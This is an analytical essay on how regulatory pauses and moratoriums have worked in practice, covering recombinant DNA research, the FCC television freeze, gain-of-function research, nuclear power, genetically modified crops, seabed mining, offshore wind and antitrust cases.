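In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species and grow them in bacteria. Nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying, say, genes from a tumor virus could infect people working with it. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at MIT, and in July they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these involved animal tumor viruses or might make bacteria more toxic or drug-resistant. The halt was voluntary, and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says it was "universally observed."

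The letter also gave the halt a task and an end point by calling for an international conference to assess the hazards. Seven months later, in February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California. They had almost no new data on the danger, but they agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, with sealed laboratories for the riskiest work and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Most of the halted experiments could then resume, though the conference advised against a few. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. By then the microbiologist Roy Curtiss had bred a weakened strain of the gut bacterium E. coli for use in such experiments.

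Most of the learning about the hazards came after the halt ended. In a worst-case experiment, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. Other work showed that the usual laboratory strain of E. coli survived poorly in the human gut. NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s they exempted most experiments. Loosening rules in response to evidence is unusual, and NIH could do it because it had kept a committee to revise them.

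The biologists who judged the danger also wanted to do the experiments, so they were hardly neutral. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the halt. The organizers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, so the conference could settle only questions of laboratory safety.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave the question to people with less at stake. In the summer of 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, objected to Harvard's plan for a containment laboratory there. The city council asked for a three-month halt on the riskier experiments, later extended it by three months, and set up a review board of eight residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer but no molecular biologists. The board questioned scientists from both sides for months, and in January 1977 it recommended letting the work go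 ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council made the recommendations law in February.

The residents learned what the experts disagreed about and whether the precautions were enough. The council needed to know this, and finding it out required no new data about bacteria. The halt lasted about seven months, and the board recommended allowing the research, though it could have recommended a ban. Biotechnology companies later clustered in Cambridge, so the halt evidently did not drive the industry away.

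### The television freeze

In 1948 American television stations were interfering with one another's signals over greater distances than engineers had expected. On September 30 the FCC stopped processing applications for new stations to revise its channel assignments. It had approved 107 stations and had hundreds of other applications waiting. The commissioners thought the revision would take months.

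The commission's task grew during the freeze. Twelve channels were too few to serve the whole country, so it had to decide whether to open the higher-frequency UHF band. It also took up color television and demands to reserve channels for education. Broadcasting Telecasting (1951), a trade magazine, reported that the chairman, Wayne Coy, hoped to finish before the freeze's third anniversary unless military production took the materials needed to build stations. That spring, Television Digest (1951) warned readers not to expect new stations before 1952. The commission lifted the freeze in April 1952, after three and a half years.

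The FCC ended its freeze on new television stations with the *Sixth Report and Order* (1952), which assigned channels to cities across the country. TV Technology's *Fifty Years Of UHF TV* reports that the order also opened the UHF band, moved dozens of existing stations to reduce interference and reserved channels for educational stations in hundreds of communities. These were real achievements, and American public television grew out of the reserved channels. But engineers had measured the interference well before 1952. Much of the remaining time went to deciding who would get which channels, a choice the commission had to make because further measurement could not settle it.

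The freeze favored companies that were already broadcasting. They faced no new local competitors for three and a half years, and many cities had only one station. The two strongest networks, NBC and CBS, used the time to sign up stations. The smaller DuMont network wanted the commission to put enough of the original channels in big cities for four networks to compete. It argued that with only one or two such channels in a city, it would have to rely on UHF stations (Broadcasting Telecasting, 1952). The commission preferred to spread channels among more towns. DuMont's network closed a few years later, partly because of this plan and partly because it was short of money. *Competition in the Broadcasting of Ideas and Entertainment*, by the lawyers Weaver and Cooley (1953), called the free licenses that followed "the largest give-away program in radio history."

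The commission had frozen new stations but not the sale of television sets. Americans owned roughly a million sets when the freeze began and more than 15 million when it ended, and almost none could receive UHF. New UHF stations therefore opened with almost no audience, and many failed. Congress had to pass a law in 1962 requiring new sets to receive both VHF and UHF. Broadcasters hardly used the highest UHF channels, which later went to cellular telephones. Collingridge's warning applies closely here, because the public bought the equipment that limited the commission's choices while the commission was still deliberating.

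### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In gain-of-function research, virologists alter viruses to see what would make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters say it helps to predict pandemics, while critics fear a laboratory accident could start one. In October 2014, after several safety failures at federal laboratories, the Obama administration stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS.

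This pause had a clearer research task than the others. Federal officials asked a biosecurity advisory board to recommend a policy, the National Academies held public meetings, and NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to estimate the risks and benefits. In 2016 the board concluded that only a small part of the research was risky enough to need extra review. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing that riskier research before funding it.

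The pause produced a policy and a clearer idea of which experiments to worry about, but less knowledge of how likely an accident was. Gryphon had to borrow many of its figures on human error from other industries because laboratories did not collect enough of their own. When funding resumed, the country still had no full count of laboratory accidents, though three years would have been long enough to start one. In the years that followed, officials sent only a handful of projects through the new review, so it produced little evidence about whether it worked.

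A broader policy was about to take effect in May 2025 when President Trump ordered a new pause until "a safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy" existed (Axios, *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research*, 2025). The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write that policy, and Reason (2025) reported in September that the office had missed the deadline. Researchers did not know what would be prohibited. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted that it was unclear whether the old categories would be kept.

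The replacement came on July 28, 2026, almost eleven months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and adds independent assessments for other risky projects, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It also restricts some research abroad. Cobb explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) that the earlier rules covered a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones depend on an experiment's possible consequences. Infection Control Today (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November and quoted experts who fear that it will stop carefully regulated work that protects public health.

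The 2025 pause met its exit condition and ended in a ban on federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. A ban can be a sound result of a pause, but here the president had asked officials to write rules and had not asked for a new measurement of the risk. The change from case-by-case review to prohibition owes more to the argument, raised in the order, that COVID-19 came from a laboratory than to anything scientists learned during the fourteen months.

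### California's nuclear moratorium

In June 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15, which would have restricted nuclear power unless the legislature declared it safe. Supporters presented it as a safety measure, while opponents called it "a thinly-disguised moratorium," according to *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (2011). Voters rejected it, but days earlier the state had passed milder laws. One barred new plants until the California Energy Commission found that a proven, federally approved method existed for disposing of high-level nuclear waste. The law exempted the Diablo Canyon plant and two units at San Onofre.

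The commission had to tell the legislature by January 1978 whether it could make the finding, and it could not. Three utilities asked it to reconsider, and it refused that March. Ryan (1978) informed federal regulators of the refusal in *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition*. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *PG&E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983). Only the federal government may judge whether a reactor is safe, but a state may decide whether one makes economic sense, and nobody could estimate the cost of waste that had no disposal site.

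California's exit condition was clear, and a finding either way was possible, but the condition depended on the federal government, which the state did not control. Federal law required Washington to start accepting spent fuel by 1998, but the planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada ran into legal, technical and political trouble, and the country still has no permanent site. Finland has built one, which suggests that the American obstacle is more political than scientific. Californian officials could wait indefinitely without neglecting any duty, because the law required them only to report on federal progress.

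The moratorium even discouraged the state from studying the question. State assembly member Lisa Calderon says energy agencies left new nuclear plants out of their 2021 models of a clean grid because of it. Her bill, AB 2647, became law on September 30, 2026. It requires the Energy Commission to assess what new reactors could contribute and what they would cost. An early version set a deadline of July 2027, which the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications considered too short for a rigorous study in *AB 2647* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026), extends the deadline to January 1, 2028, and adds the cost of keeping fuel secure to the assessment. The commission must also recommend changes to state law, including the moratorium, which stays in force in the meantime.

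Opponents of nuclear power see no reason to reconsider the moratorium. Haakon Williams of the Committee to Bridge the Gap, an antinuclear group, told Sierra Daily News that after fifty years the country is no closer to a responsible solution (*Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*). He is right on the moratorium's original terms. But *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) reports that lawmakers now worry less about storing spent fuel and more about reaching the state's goal of carbon-free electricity by 2045. The drawbacks of waiting have changed, and the moratorium's exit condition did not allow for that.

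California probably lost less from the moratorium than its length suggests. American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors after the 1970s, even in states that welcomed them, because reactors were expensive and demand for electricity grew slowly. California would lose more from now on if new designs prove affordable, a question the 2028 study should help answer.

### Evidence that a pause was well used

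Waiting can be the right choice even when a technology turns out to be safe, so the outcome is a poor measure of how well people used a pause. A comparison of their beliefs and actions before and after it is better evidence.

The simplest check is to have experts record, when a pause begins and again when it ends, how likely they think serious harm is and what finding would change their minds. If their estimates have not changed, either nobody ran any tests or the tests were too weak to matter. A higher estimate would also count as learning, as would a change in what the experts disagree about. Nobody appears to have collected such forecasts for any of the five pauses, which is one reason people still argue about them.

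Budgets and staff lists show whether anyone was working on the question. If officials used the delay to learn, the final rules should also differ from those they would have written at the start, and particular findings should explain the differences. NIH's relaxation of its recombinant DNA guidelines passes this test. The television plan partly passes, because the greater distances between stations were based on measurements, but much of the rest came from bargaining.

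Researchers can then look at places that did not pause. If people there learned the same things at the same time, the pause may have protected people but did not add to knowledge. The US delay in approving thalidomide looks even worse in this comparison, because the evidence that protected American patients came from patients harmed in other countries. A government that wants to benefit from waiting without relying on harm to people elsewhere has to pay for research or allow a small trial.

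What happens when nobody acts also matters. The essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that temporary moratoriums tend to continue by default. Its example is Germany, which suspended its oldest reactors for three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, then decided to close all its reactors. The five American cases are mixed. The recombinant DNA halt ended after seven months because the conference had a set date, while California's moratorium has no end date and needs a positive finding to end.

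A pause that expires unless someone renews it forces the people who want more time to explain why. That was the merit of the 60-day clock, but it was also dangerous, because thalidomide would have gone on sale in the United States if Kelsey had fallen ill and no colleague had answered in time. A safer version would keep the fixed dates and require officials to publish at each one what they had learned and what they still needed to know, but a missed deadline would not trigger automatic approval.

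## Whether the activity stops, moves elsewhere or is replaced

Even a well-used pause can do harm if what happens in the meantime is worse than the activity it delayed. People keep using electricity while a reactor stands idle, and carmakers keep buying nickel while a mine waits for its permit. A dirtier substitute may meet that demand, the activity may move to another jurisdiction, or its sponsors may bypass the authority that imposed the delay.

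Suppose a delay stops an activity that would do 10 units of harm, but a share s of the activity comes back in another form. That form would do R units of harm if it replaced the whole activity. The delay then reduces harm by 10 − sR.

| What happens during the delay | s | R | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activity stops | 0 | – | −10 |
| 40% comes back, equally harmful | 0.4 | 10 | −6 |
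| All of it moves to a place with the same rules | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| A substitute 2.5 times as harmful replaces it all | 1 | 25 | +15 |

If the substitute is 2.5 times as harmful, the delay reduces harm only when less than 40% of the activity is replaced. The coal closures that Drake and York studied were close to the second row, because surviving coal units replaced 40% of the lost power. Harm fell by less than 60%, because gas plants, which also pollute, supplied some of the rest.

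### Reactors and the coal that replaced them

The clearest evidence of a worse substitute comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility that ran the largest power system in the United States in 1985. Federal regulators inspected reactors much more strictly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They recorded 652 violations at TVA's Browns Ferry plant between 1981 and 1984, and in March 1985 TVA shut down all three of the plant's reactors to correct the problems. In August it also closed both reactors at its Sequoyah plant, because a contractor had found that operators could not safely shut them down in an accident. Sequoyah stayed closed until late 1988 and Browns Ferry for about five years.

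Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, used monthly output records for each of TVA's plants and found that coal plants replaced the missing nuclear power one for one. TVA generated all its own power, so the replacement had to come from its own plants, and a drought kept its dams from producing more.

Severnini then compared births in counties where coal plants increased output with births in counties where output hardly changed, in the 18 months before and after the shutdown. Where airborne particles rose above 50 micrograms per cubic meter, babies weighed about 134 grams less. Below that level there was no significant effect. The federal limit was 75 micrograms, so the extra pollution harmed babies without exceeding it.

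This doesn't prove that TVA should have kept the reactors running, because Sequoyah had a serious defect and Severnini did not estimate how much accident risk the shutdown removed. But regulators were watching the reactors much more closely than the coal plants. If they had weighed both risks, they might have pressed for faster repairs, or for filters on the coal plants until the reactors reopened.

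Other closures had similar results, though the replacement fuels differed. When a large Californian nuclear plant closed in 2012, gas plants in the state filled most of the gap. Germany burned more fossil fuel after it closed about half its reactors in 2011, and Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimate the social cost at three to eight billion euros a year.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, try to estimate how many reactors worldwide went unbuilt after the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. They compare the yearly growth in the number of working reactors before and after the accident in the 34 countries that have ever had nuclear power. Growth fell by 0.3 reactors per country per year on their simplest estimate, and by more than 0.6 after they allowed for national income or each country's own trend. Most of the fall was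 in democracies, where voters and interest groups have more chances to intervene between approval and completion. An earlier version of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), attributed this to longer construction delays in those countries. Italy went beyond delay, phasing out its reactors and banning new ones after a 1987 referendum, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank.

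To estimate the years of life lost to pollution, Makarin and colleagues multiply 0.301 missing plants per country per year by 34 countries and 38 years, which gives 389 missing plants. They then use satellite data from 2001 to 2020 to measure particle pollution over the city nearest each nuclear plant. In their preferred estimate, this pollution fell by nearly a fifth after a plant opened. They calculate that each plant saves about 816,000 years of life by keeping the air cleaner, so the 389 missing plants mean about 318 million years of life lost.

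The paper warns readers not to take the total literally, and there are good reasons to think it is too high. The 389 counts reactors, but the 816,000 is for a whole plant, which often has several. If the average plant had two reactors, the total would fall by half. The method also attributes every difference between the years before and after 1986 to Chernobyl. Extrapolating the earlier trend gives 173 missing plants in the United States alone, although American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors years before the accident. On the other hand, the calculation uses the smallest of the three estimates of the slowdown, which lowers the total.

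The study has firmer evidence of another worse substitute, the older version of the same technology. Voters supported delaying new reactors because they feared accidents, but democracies that stopped building kept their old, more dangerous reactors running past their planned retirement dates. After Chernobyl, their reactors became nearly four years older on average relative to those in other countries, and the predicted accident rate rose with age. Newer designs have an estimated 3 to 60 core-damage accidents per 100 million years of operation, compared with about 1,000 for the older generation.

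The main reply is that cost would have stopped many of these plants anyway. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* argues that the accident was only one reason for the industry's decline. Since the 1980s companies have abandoned about 90 reactors during construction, 40 of them in the United States. In 2017 two South Carolina utilities abandoned a pair of reactors after long delays and cost overruns, and the estimated cost of a similar pair in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion. On this view, high costs would have left a gap for coal and gas whatever regulators did.

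This reply is right about many individual plants, but cost and delay were linked. Regulators often changed the requirements for a reactor during construction, which meant tearing out finished work and paying interest for longer. China shows that reactors need not become more expensive. Makarin and colleagues report that recent Chinese reactors took four to six years and cost about $2 billion each, and Deep Policy Lab's *Can China Break the ‘Cost Curse’ of Nuclear Power?* (2025) attributes this to the country's industrial policy. But China also has state finance and builds many reactors at once, so we can't tell from its record how much of the Western overrun came from procedure.

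The Tennessee study therefore gives better evidence on what replaces nuclear power when it stops, but it does not cover how many reactors delay prevented. The Chernobyl study addresses that larger question, but with a much weaker method.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

An activity delayed on one continent can still expand on another. In 1998 the European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops. In June 1999 five member states, led by France, made the halt explicit by declaring that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labeling the crops and tracing them through the food chain. The EU never passed a law to impose the halt. Applications stalled, and the European Commission denied that a moratorium existed.

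The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. Together they grew 80% of the world's genetically modified crops, according to *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* (2006), from the EU's research news service, CORDIS. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium in practice from June 1999 to August 2003. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the panel considered this a procedural decision to delay final approvals.

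WTO rules let a government restrict a food or plant for health reasons if it has assessed the risk scientifically, and separately require it to finish its approval procedures without undue delay. Telos' *GMO’s, WTO and the EU* explains that the panel did not treat the moratorium as a health measure, so the EU lost on the rule about delay. The IISD, a policy institute that reports on environmental negotiations, counts 24 delayed products. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe, and CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* notes that the EU kept its right to assess seeds before approving them.

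The ruling came too late to shorten the delay. The EU had adopted its labeling and tracing rules in 2003 and approved a sweet maize, Bt-11, in 2004, so the panel made no recommendation about the general moratorium. The five states had in effect set a condition for ending the moratorium, and the EU met it while the case was still running.

Between 1998 and 2004, farmers outside the EU roughly tripled the area they planted with genetically modified crops, mostly in North and South America. American maize exports to the EU collapsed because shippers could not keep unapproved varieties out of their cargoes. Soybeans kept arriving for animal feed because the EU had approved the main modified variety in 1996. The halt kept new crops out of European fields and some of them out of European ports, but it did not slow the technology's spread across the Americas.

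Whether that counts as failure depends on the harm Europeans feared. If they feared that modified plants would cross with wild relatives or damage insects in Europe, keeping the seeds out of European fields worked, even if farmers planted them elsewhere. If they feared the food itself, the imported soybeans left a large gap in their protection. If they objected to the technology everywhere, the halt achieved little. Europeans could also learn from other people's experience, as Americans did by waiting on thalidomide, although the farmers abroad chose to take the risk.

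A delay by a large buyer can also discourage an activity in other countries instead of moving it there. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States told the panel that Europe's moratorium had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict the crops and hinder research on them. The EU replied that WTO members have a right to assess risks carefully before putting such products on the market. Countries that hope to sell to Europe have a reason to follow its rules. Europe's influence makes delay more effective, but it also burdens farmers abroad who had no vote in the decision.

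### Mining the seabed without the seabed authority

The seabed dispute is about who has the power to decide. Lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the floor of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, mostly beyond any country's waters. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes these minerals the common heritage of humankind and gives the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, the sole power to license mining there. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), but has not authorized any commercial mining. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that negotiations on the mining rules will continue into 2027.

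By the end of July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause on deep-sea mining until scientists know more, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Biologists have never sampled large parts of the deep sea, and many of its species grow slowly, so damage could last a very long time. Some opponents hope that waiting will also remove the need for the metals. Lithium iron phosphate batteries contain no nickel or cobalt, and by 2024 they had nearly half of the electric-car battery market. However, most nickel goes into stainless steel, so batteries without nickel would reduce demand for it but not end it.

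The wait is producing less knowledge than its supporters want. The Authority's technical commission reported in July that many contractors were spending far less on exploration than they had planned, which the contractors blamed on the lack of mining rules. Much of the baseline data on the deep sea comes from exploration. Companies will not pay for it indefinitely without a prospect of mining, so public money would have to replace theirs.

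The law of the sea includes a provision against endless delay. Under a 1994 agreement, a member state can notify the Authority that one of its companies intends to apply to mine, and the Authority then has two years to finish its rules. If it misses the deadline, it must still consider an application, although lawyers disagree about whether it would have to approve one. Nauru, a Pacific island state, gave this notice in June 2021 for Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The Authority had not finished the rules when the deadline passed in July 2023. Unlike the 60-day limit for American drugs in 1960, the two-year limit did not lead to automatic approval, and the company did not apply.

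In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would seek a permit from the United States instead. The United States never joined the convention and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. In April President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, had already warned that mining outside the convention would break international law.

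The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency in charge, then removed a delay of its own. Under its old rules a company had to hold an exploration license before it could apply to mine. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), a rule that took effect in January, lets a company apply for both at once. NOAA justified the change partly by saying that American applicants could now use the mapping and testing that companies and agencies had done under other legal systems. The years of waiting in Jamaica therefore helped make it quicker for companies to leave for the American system. Of 24,441 comments on the proposal, 24,156 opposed it or seabed mining in general. Most were copies of a few letters, but 1,477 of the 1,736 individual submissions were also opposed.

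Opponents of the company are using delay in the new forum too. In September 2026 conservation groups sued over NOAA's certification of The Metals Company's exploration application, the first under Trump. They say the agency published none of the documents the law requires (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects a decision on its license and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Within American waters, where the convention's rules on international minerals do not apply, the government awarded its first seabed exploration leases in November. The bid was $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever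 Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026).

The Metals Company has also kept its exploration contract with the Authority, which it holds through its subsidiary NORI. The Authority extended the contract in July, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026). NORI and a sister company are also suing the Authority over how it handled possible breaches of their contracts. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls these the first contentious cases brought before the international court's seabed chamber.

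So far the delay has held, since no company has mined these minerals commercially in international waters. The convention bars its members from recognizing mineral rights acquired outside its system, so a company with an American permit could have more trouble refining the metals in a member state or finding insurers and partners there.

It is less clear whether a faster Authority would have kept the company in its system. Supporters of mining say the company left because the Authority never finished the rules. Opponents answer that it would have left whenever Washington offered better terms, and that finishing weak rules to keep one company would have defeated the purpose of having them. Both accounts fit the order of events, but the 46 countries could reduce the risk of unregulated mining by agreeing to strict rules soon only if the first is right.

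### When to expect displacement

Researchers have studied displacement mostly one case at a time, so any general prediction is a rule of thumb. Three features explain most of what happened in the cases above, and cases from earlier sections help show where these features don't predict the outcome.

An activity moves easily when the things it depends on can move. A company can send seeds or a mining vessel almost anywhere, but a pipeline has to connect a particular gas field with particular customers. A data center falls in between, because it can often be built in the next county instead but still needs power and a network connection.

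An activity can also move only if another country or company is willing to take it up. The United States could license seabed mining because it had never joined the convention, and a rival AI developer can build what a more cautious company postpones. Biologists could easily have taken their recombinant DNA work to another country in 1974, but few seem to have done so, because colleagues abroad respected the same halt and everyone expected it to be short. Delay works better on movable activities when it is brief or when the likely destinations have joined it.

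Steady demand matters most to whether a substitute replaces the activity. Households in Tennessee used as much electricity after the reactors closed as before, so other sources had to supply it. Many cancelled coal plants needed no replacement because the recession had cut demand. Demand for cellular telephones was strong, but they had no close substitute, and a New Yorker could not use a Swedish network at home. That delay therefore displaced little, and customers went without.

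Settling a disputed case requires records from outside the place that imposed the delay. The TVA case was easy to study because only TVA's own plants could supply replacement power, and investigators had monthly output for all of them. In most disputes, researchers first have to decide where the activity could have gone. For crops, they then need data on planted area and trade by variety, both in countries that approved the seeds and in those that did not. For seabed mining, they need records of each contractor's spending and applications in every forum, starting before 2021.

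The records should also start well before the delay. Otherwise a trend already under way, such as the fall in American reactor orders, will look like an effect of the delay. Finally, both sides need an estimate of harm per unit for the activity and for its replacement. Opponents of a project usually have the figure for the activity, and its developers usually have the figure for the replacement. Severnini measured the harm from coal but had no figure for the accidents that the closed reactors might have caused, and without it we can't tell whether the Tennessee shutdown was a mistake.

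## Who gains when a case takes years

Even when a delay stops an activity without pushing it elsewhere, it can benefit the wrong people. Anyone with legal standing and enough money can use the procedures that cause delay. Environmental groups used them against coal plants, a fossil fuel billionaire helped pay for their use against a wind farm, and developers now sue counties over moratoriums on data centers. Delay usually benefits the side that can tolerate the status quo while the case runs, which tends to be whoever already has the market or the site.

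### Cape Wind

In 2001 a private developer proposed the first offshore wind farm in the United States, with 130 turbines in Nantucket Sound, off Cape Cod. Its main opponent was the Alliance to Protect Nantucket Sound. The group's largest funder was the fossil fuel billionaire Bill Koch, according to *Federal Court Clears Path for Pioneering Cape Wind Offshore Wind Project* (2014) by NRDC, an environmental group that supported the wind farm. Members of the Kennedy family also opposed it, and both the Kochs and the Kennedys had houses on that shore.

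Katherine Kennedy (2014) noted in *Another Legal Victory for America's First Offshore Wind Project* that, by the company's count, opponents of Cape Wind had filed 32 cases by the end of 2014. They lost most of them. In March 2014 a federal court rejected every claim in four lawsuits that could have stopped the project. But Kaplan Kirsch & Rockwell recalls in *Firm Client the Town of Barnstable Celebrates the End of Cape Wind* that in 2011 it persuaded an appeals court to reverse the Federal Aviation Administration's finding that the turbines were no hazard to aircraft. The agency studied the question again and reached the same conclusion in 2012.

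Cape Wind needed buyers for its power before anyone would lend it the money to build. Two utilities, National Grid and NSTAR, had agreed to buy 77.5% of the output for 15 years if the company met financing and construction deadlines at the end of 2014. That year it had commitments for about 60% of the $2.5 billion cost and expected to complete the financing by December, according to National Geographic's *First U.S. Offshore Wind Farm Wins Federal Funds, Courtroom Fights*. It missed the deadlines, and both utilities cancelled in January 2015. North American Windpower's *Cape Wind Officially Pulls The Plug* reports the company's view that it had won its appeals but opponents' endless opportunities for delay had used up the time in its contracts. The company surrendered its federal lease in December 2017.

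The utilities had their own financial reason to leave. National Grid had agreed to pay 18.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, rising 3.5% a year to about 30 cents in the fifteenth year, and gas power had since become much cheaper.

Opponents caused only part of the delay. The Alliance to Protect Nantucket Sound's *Cape Wind* notes that in 2001 no federal agency had authority to lease the seabed for wind farms. Congress created that authority in 2005, and officials finished the rules in 2009. The government then chose areas with fewer conflicts, where later projects such as Vineyard Wind went ahead.

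Cape Wind's developer lost its contracts and its investment, but electricity customers may have gained. In 2018 Massachusetts utilities agreed to buy Vineyard Wind's power at starting prices of 7.4 cents per kilowatt-hour for half of the output and 6.5 cents for the rest. Vineyard Wind's 62 turbines can produce 806 megawatts, while Cape Wind's 130 would have produced up to 468. If gas power cost 6 cents, Cape Wind's customers would have paid an extra 12.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first year. A gas plant emits about 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so they would have paid more than $300 for each ton avoided.

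However, the larger turbines existed because European countries kept building offshore wind farms while Cape Wind was in court. As with thalidomide, Americans learned from people who had not waited. If every country had delayed its first projects as Massachusetts residents delayed Cape Wind, turbines would probably have stayed small and expensive. The wait also left the American industry with very few finished projects when a president hostile to offshore wind took office in 2025.

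### When the government orders the halt

In April 2025 the Interior Department ordered work to stop on Empire Wind, an offshore wind farm near New York. Officials lifted the order a month later, after lawmakers and diplomats lobbied hard, according to Canary Media's *Revolution Wind's stop-work order has been lifted. What happens next?* On August 22 the department halted Revolution Wind, a $6.2 billion project off Rhode Island that was 80% finished. It cited national security interests but did not say what they were.

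The owners already had the site, the permits and most of the turbines, but that did not protect them this time, because the order left their ships and crews idle at a cost of $2.3 million a day. Judge Royce Lamberth took that figure into account, CBS News reported, and on September 22 he granted a preliminary injunction that let work resume. He called the government's explanations "the height of arbitrary and capricious," according to WorkBoat's *Revolution Wind cleared to restart work*. The 31-day stoppage had cost roughly $71 million, a little over 1% of the project's price.

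The department tried again on December 22, with an order covering five wind farms. Saving Seafood (2026) reports that Lamberth let Revolution Wind, then almost 90% complete, restart in January. By early February, judges had allowed the other four to resume.

These rulings determined who would bear the losses from the delay while the lawsuits were undecided. Cape Wind had no such remedy, because a judge can suspend a government order within weeks but cannot make a bank lend to a company that opponents are suing.

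### A market that changes during the trial

Antitrust defendants, like Cape Wind's opponents, often already have what the lawsuit is about and can keep using it until they lose.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued IBM for monopolizing general-purpose computers. The trial began in 1975 and produced more than 100,000 pages of transcript. In January 1982 the head of the department's antitrust division, William Baxter, dropped the case, calling it without merit. By then smaller computers were doing much of the work that had once needed an IBM mainframe, other companies sold equipment that plugged into IBM's machines, and personal computers were on sale. No judge decided whether IBM had broken the law in the 1960s. The case may still have had an effect. The legal scholar Tim Wu argues that years under prosecution made IBM more cautious and gave independent software companies room to grow.

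The Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020. It argued that the company had kept a monopoly in "personal social networking," meaning apps for keeping up with friends, by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The commission had allowed both purchases at the time. After a six-week trial in 2025, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta (*Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, 2025).

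Boasberg's decision depended on which year's market he examined. The law that lets the FTC go straight to federal court covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and he read this to mean that the FTC had to prove Meta had a monopoly at the time of judgment. By 2025, friends' posts took up only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. They spent most of the rest on videos from strangers, much as they did on TikTok. Boasberg therefore put TikTok and YouTube in the same market as Meta's apps, which gave Meta about 30% of the time people spent there. Without YouTube, Meta's share was 54% by the FTC's expert's figures, still below what courts usually require to find a monopoly.

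The result might have been different if the court had judged the market as it was in 2020. Boasberg wrote that friend-sharing apps may have been a separate market when the FTC sued, and noted that his 2021 and 2022 rulings on whether to dismiss the case had not mentioned TikTok. The FTC's own delays also mattered. It sued eight years after the Instagram purchase, and Boasberg dismissed its first complaint because it had merely asserted that Facebook was a monopoly.

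Meta also helped change the market by filling its apps with short videos after TikTok became popular. Salop, Collard-Wexler, Ederer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* that other companies could deliberately copy this sequence by monopolizing one market, expanding into a neighboring one, and then arguing that the two are a single market in which they have plenty of rivals.

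They also argue that a long-lasting monopoly can look competitive to anyone who measures it late. A monopolist raises its price until a further rise would drive away too many customers. An investigator who then finds that customers would leave if the price went up may conclude that competition is strong. Economists call this the Cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case about du Pont's packaging film. Meta's apps are free, so the equivalent of a price rise is a worse app with more advertisements. Boasberg found that the apps had improved over the years, which is evidence against such a decline, though they might have improved more if Instagram had been independent.

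The search case against Google went differently because the Justice Department sued under another law, which does not require the violation to be ongoing at the time of judgment. It filed the case in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, mainly by paying browser and phone companies for more than a decade to make its search engine the default. A hearing on remedies followed in 2025, by which time many people were asking chatbots their questions.

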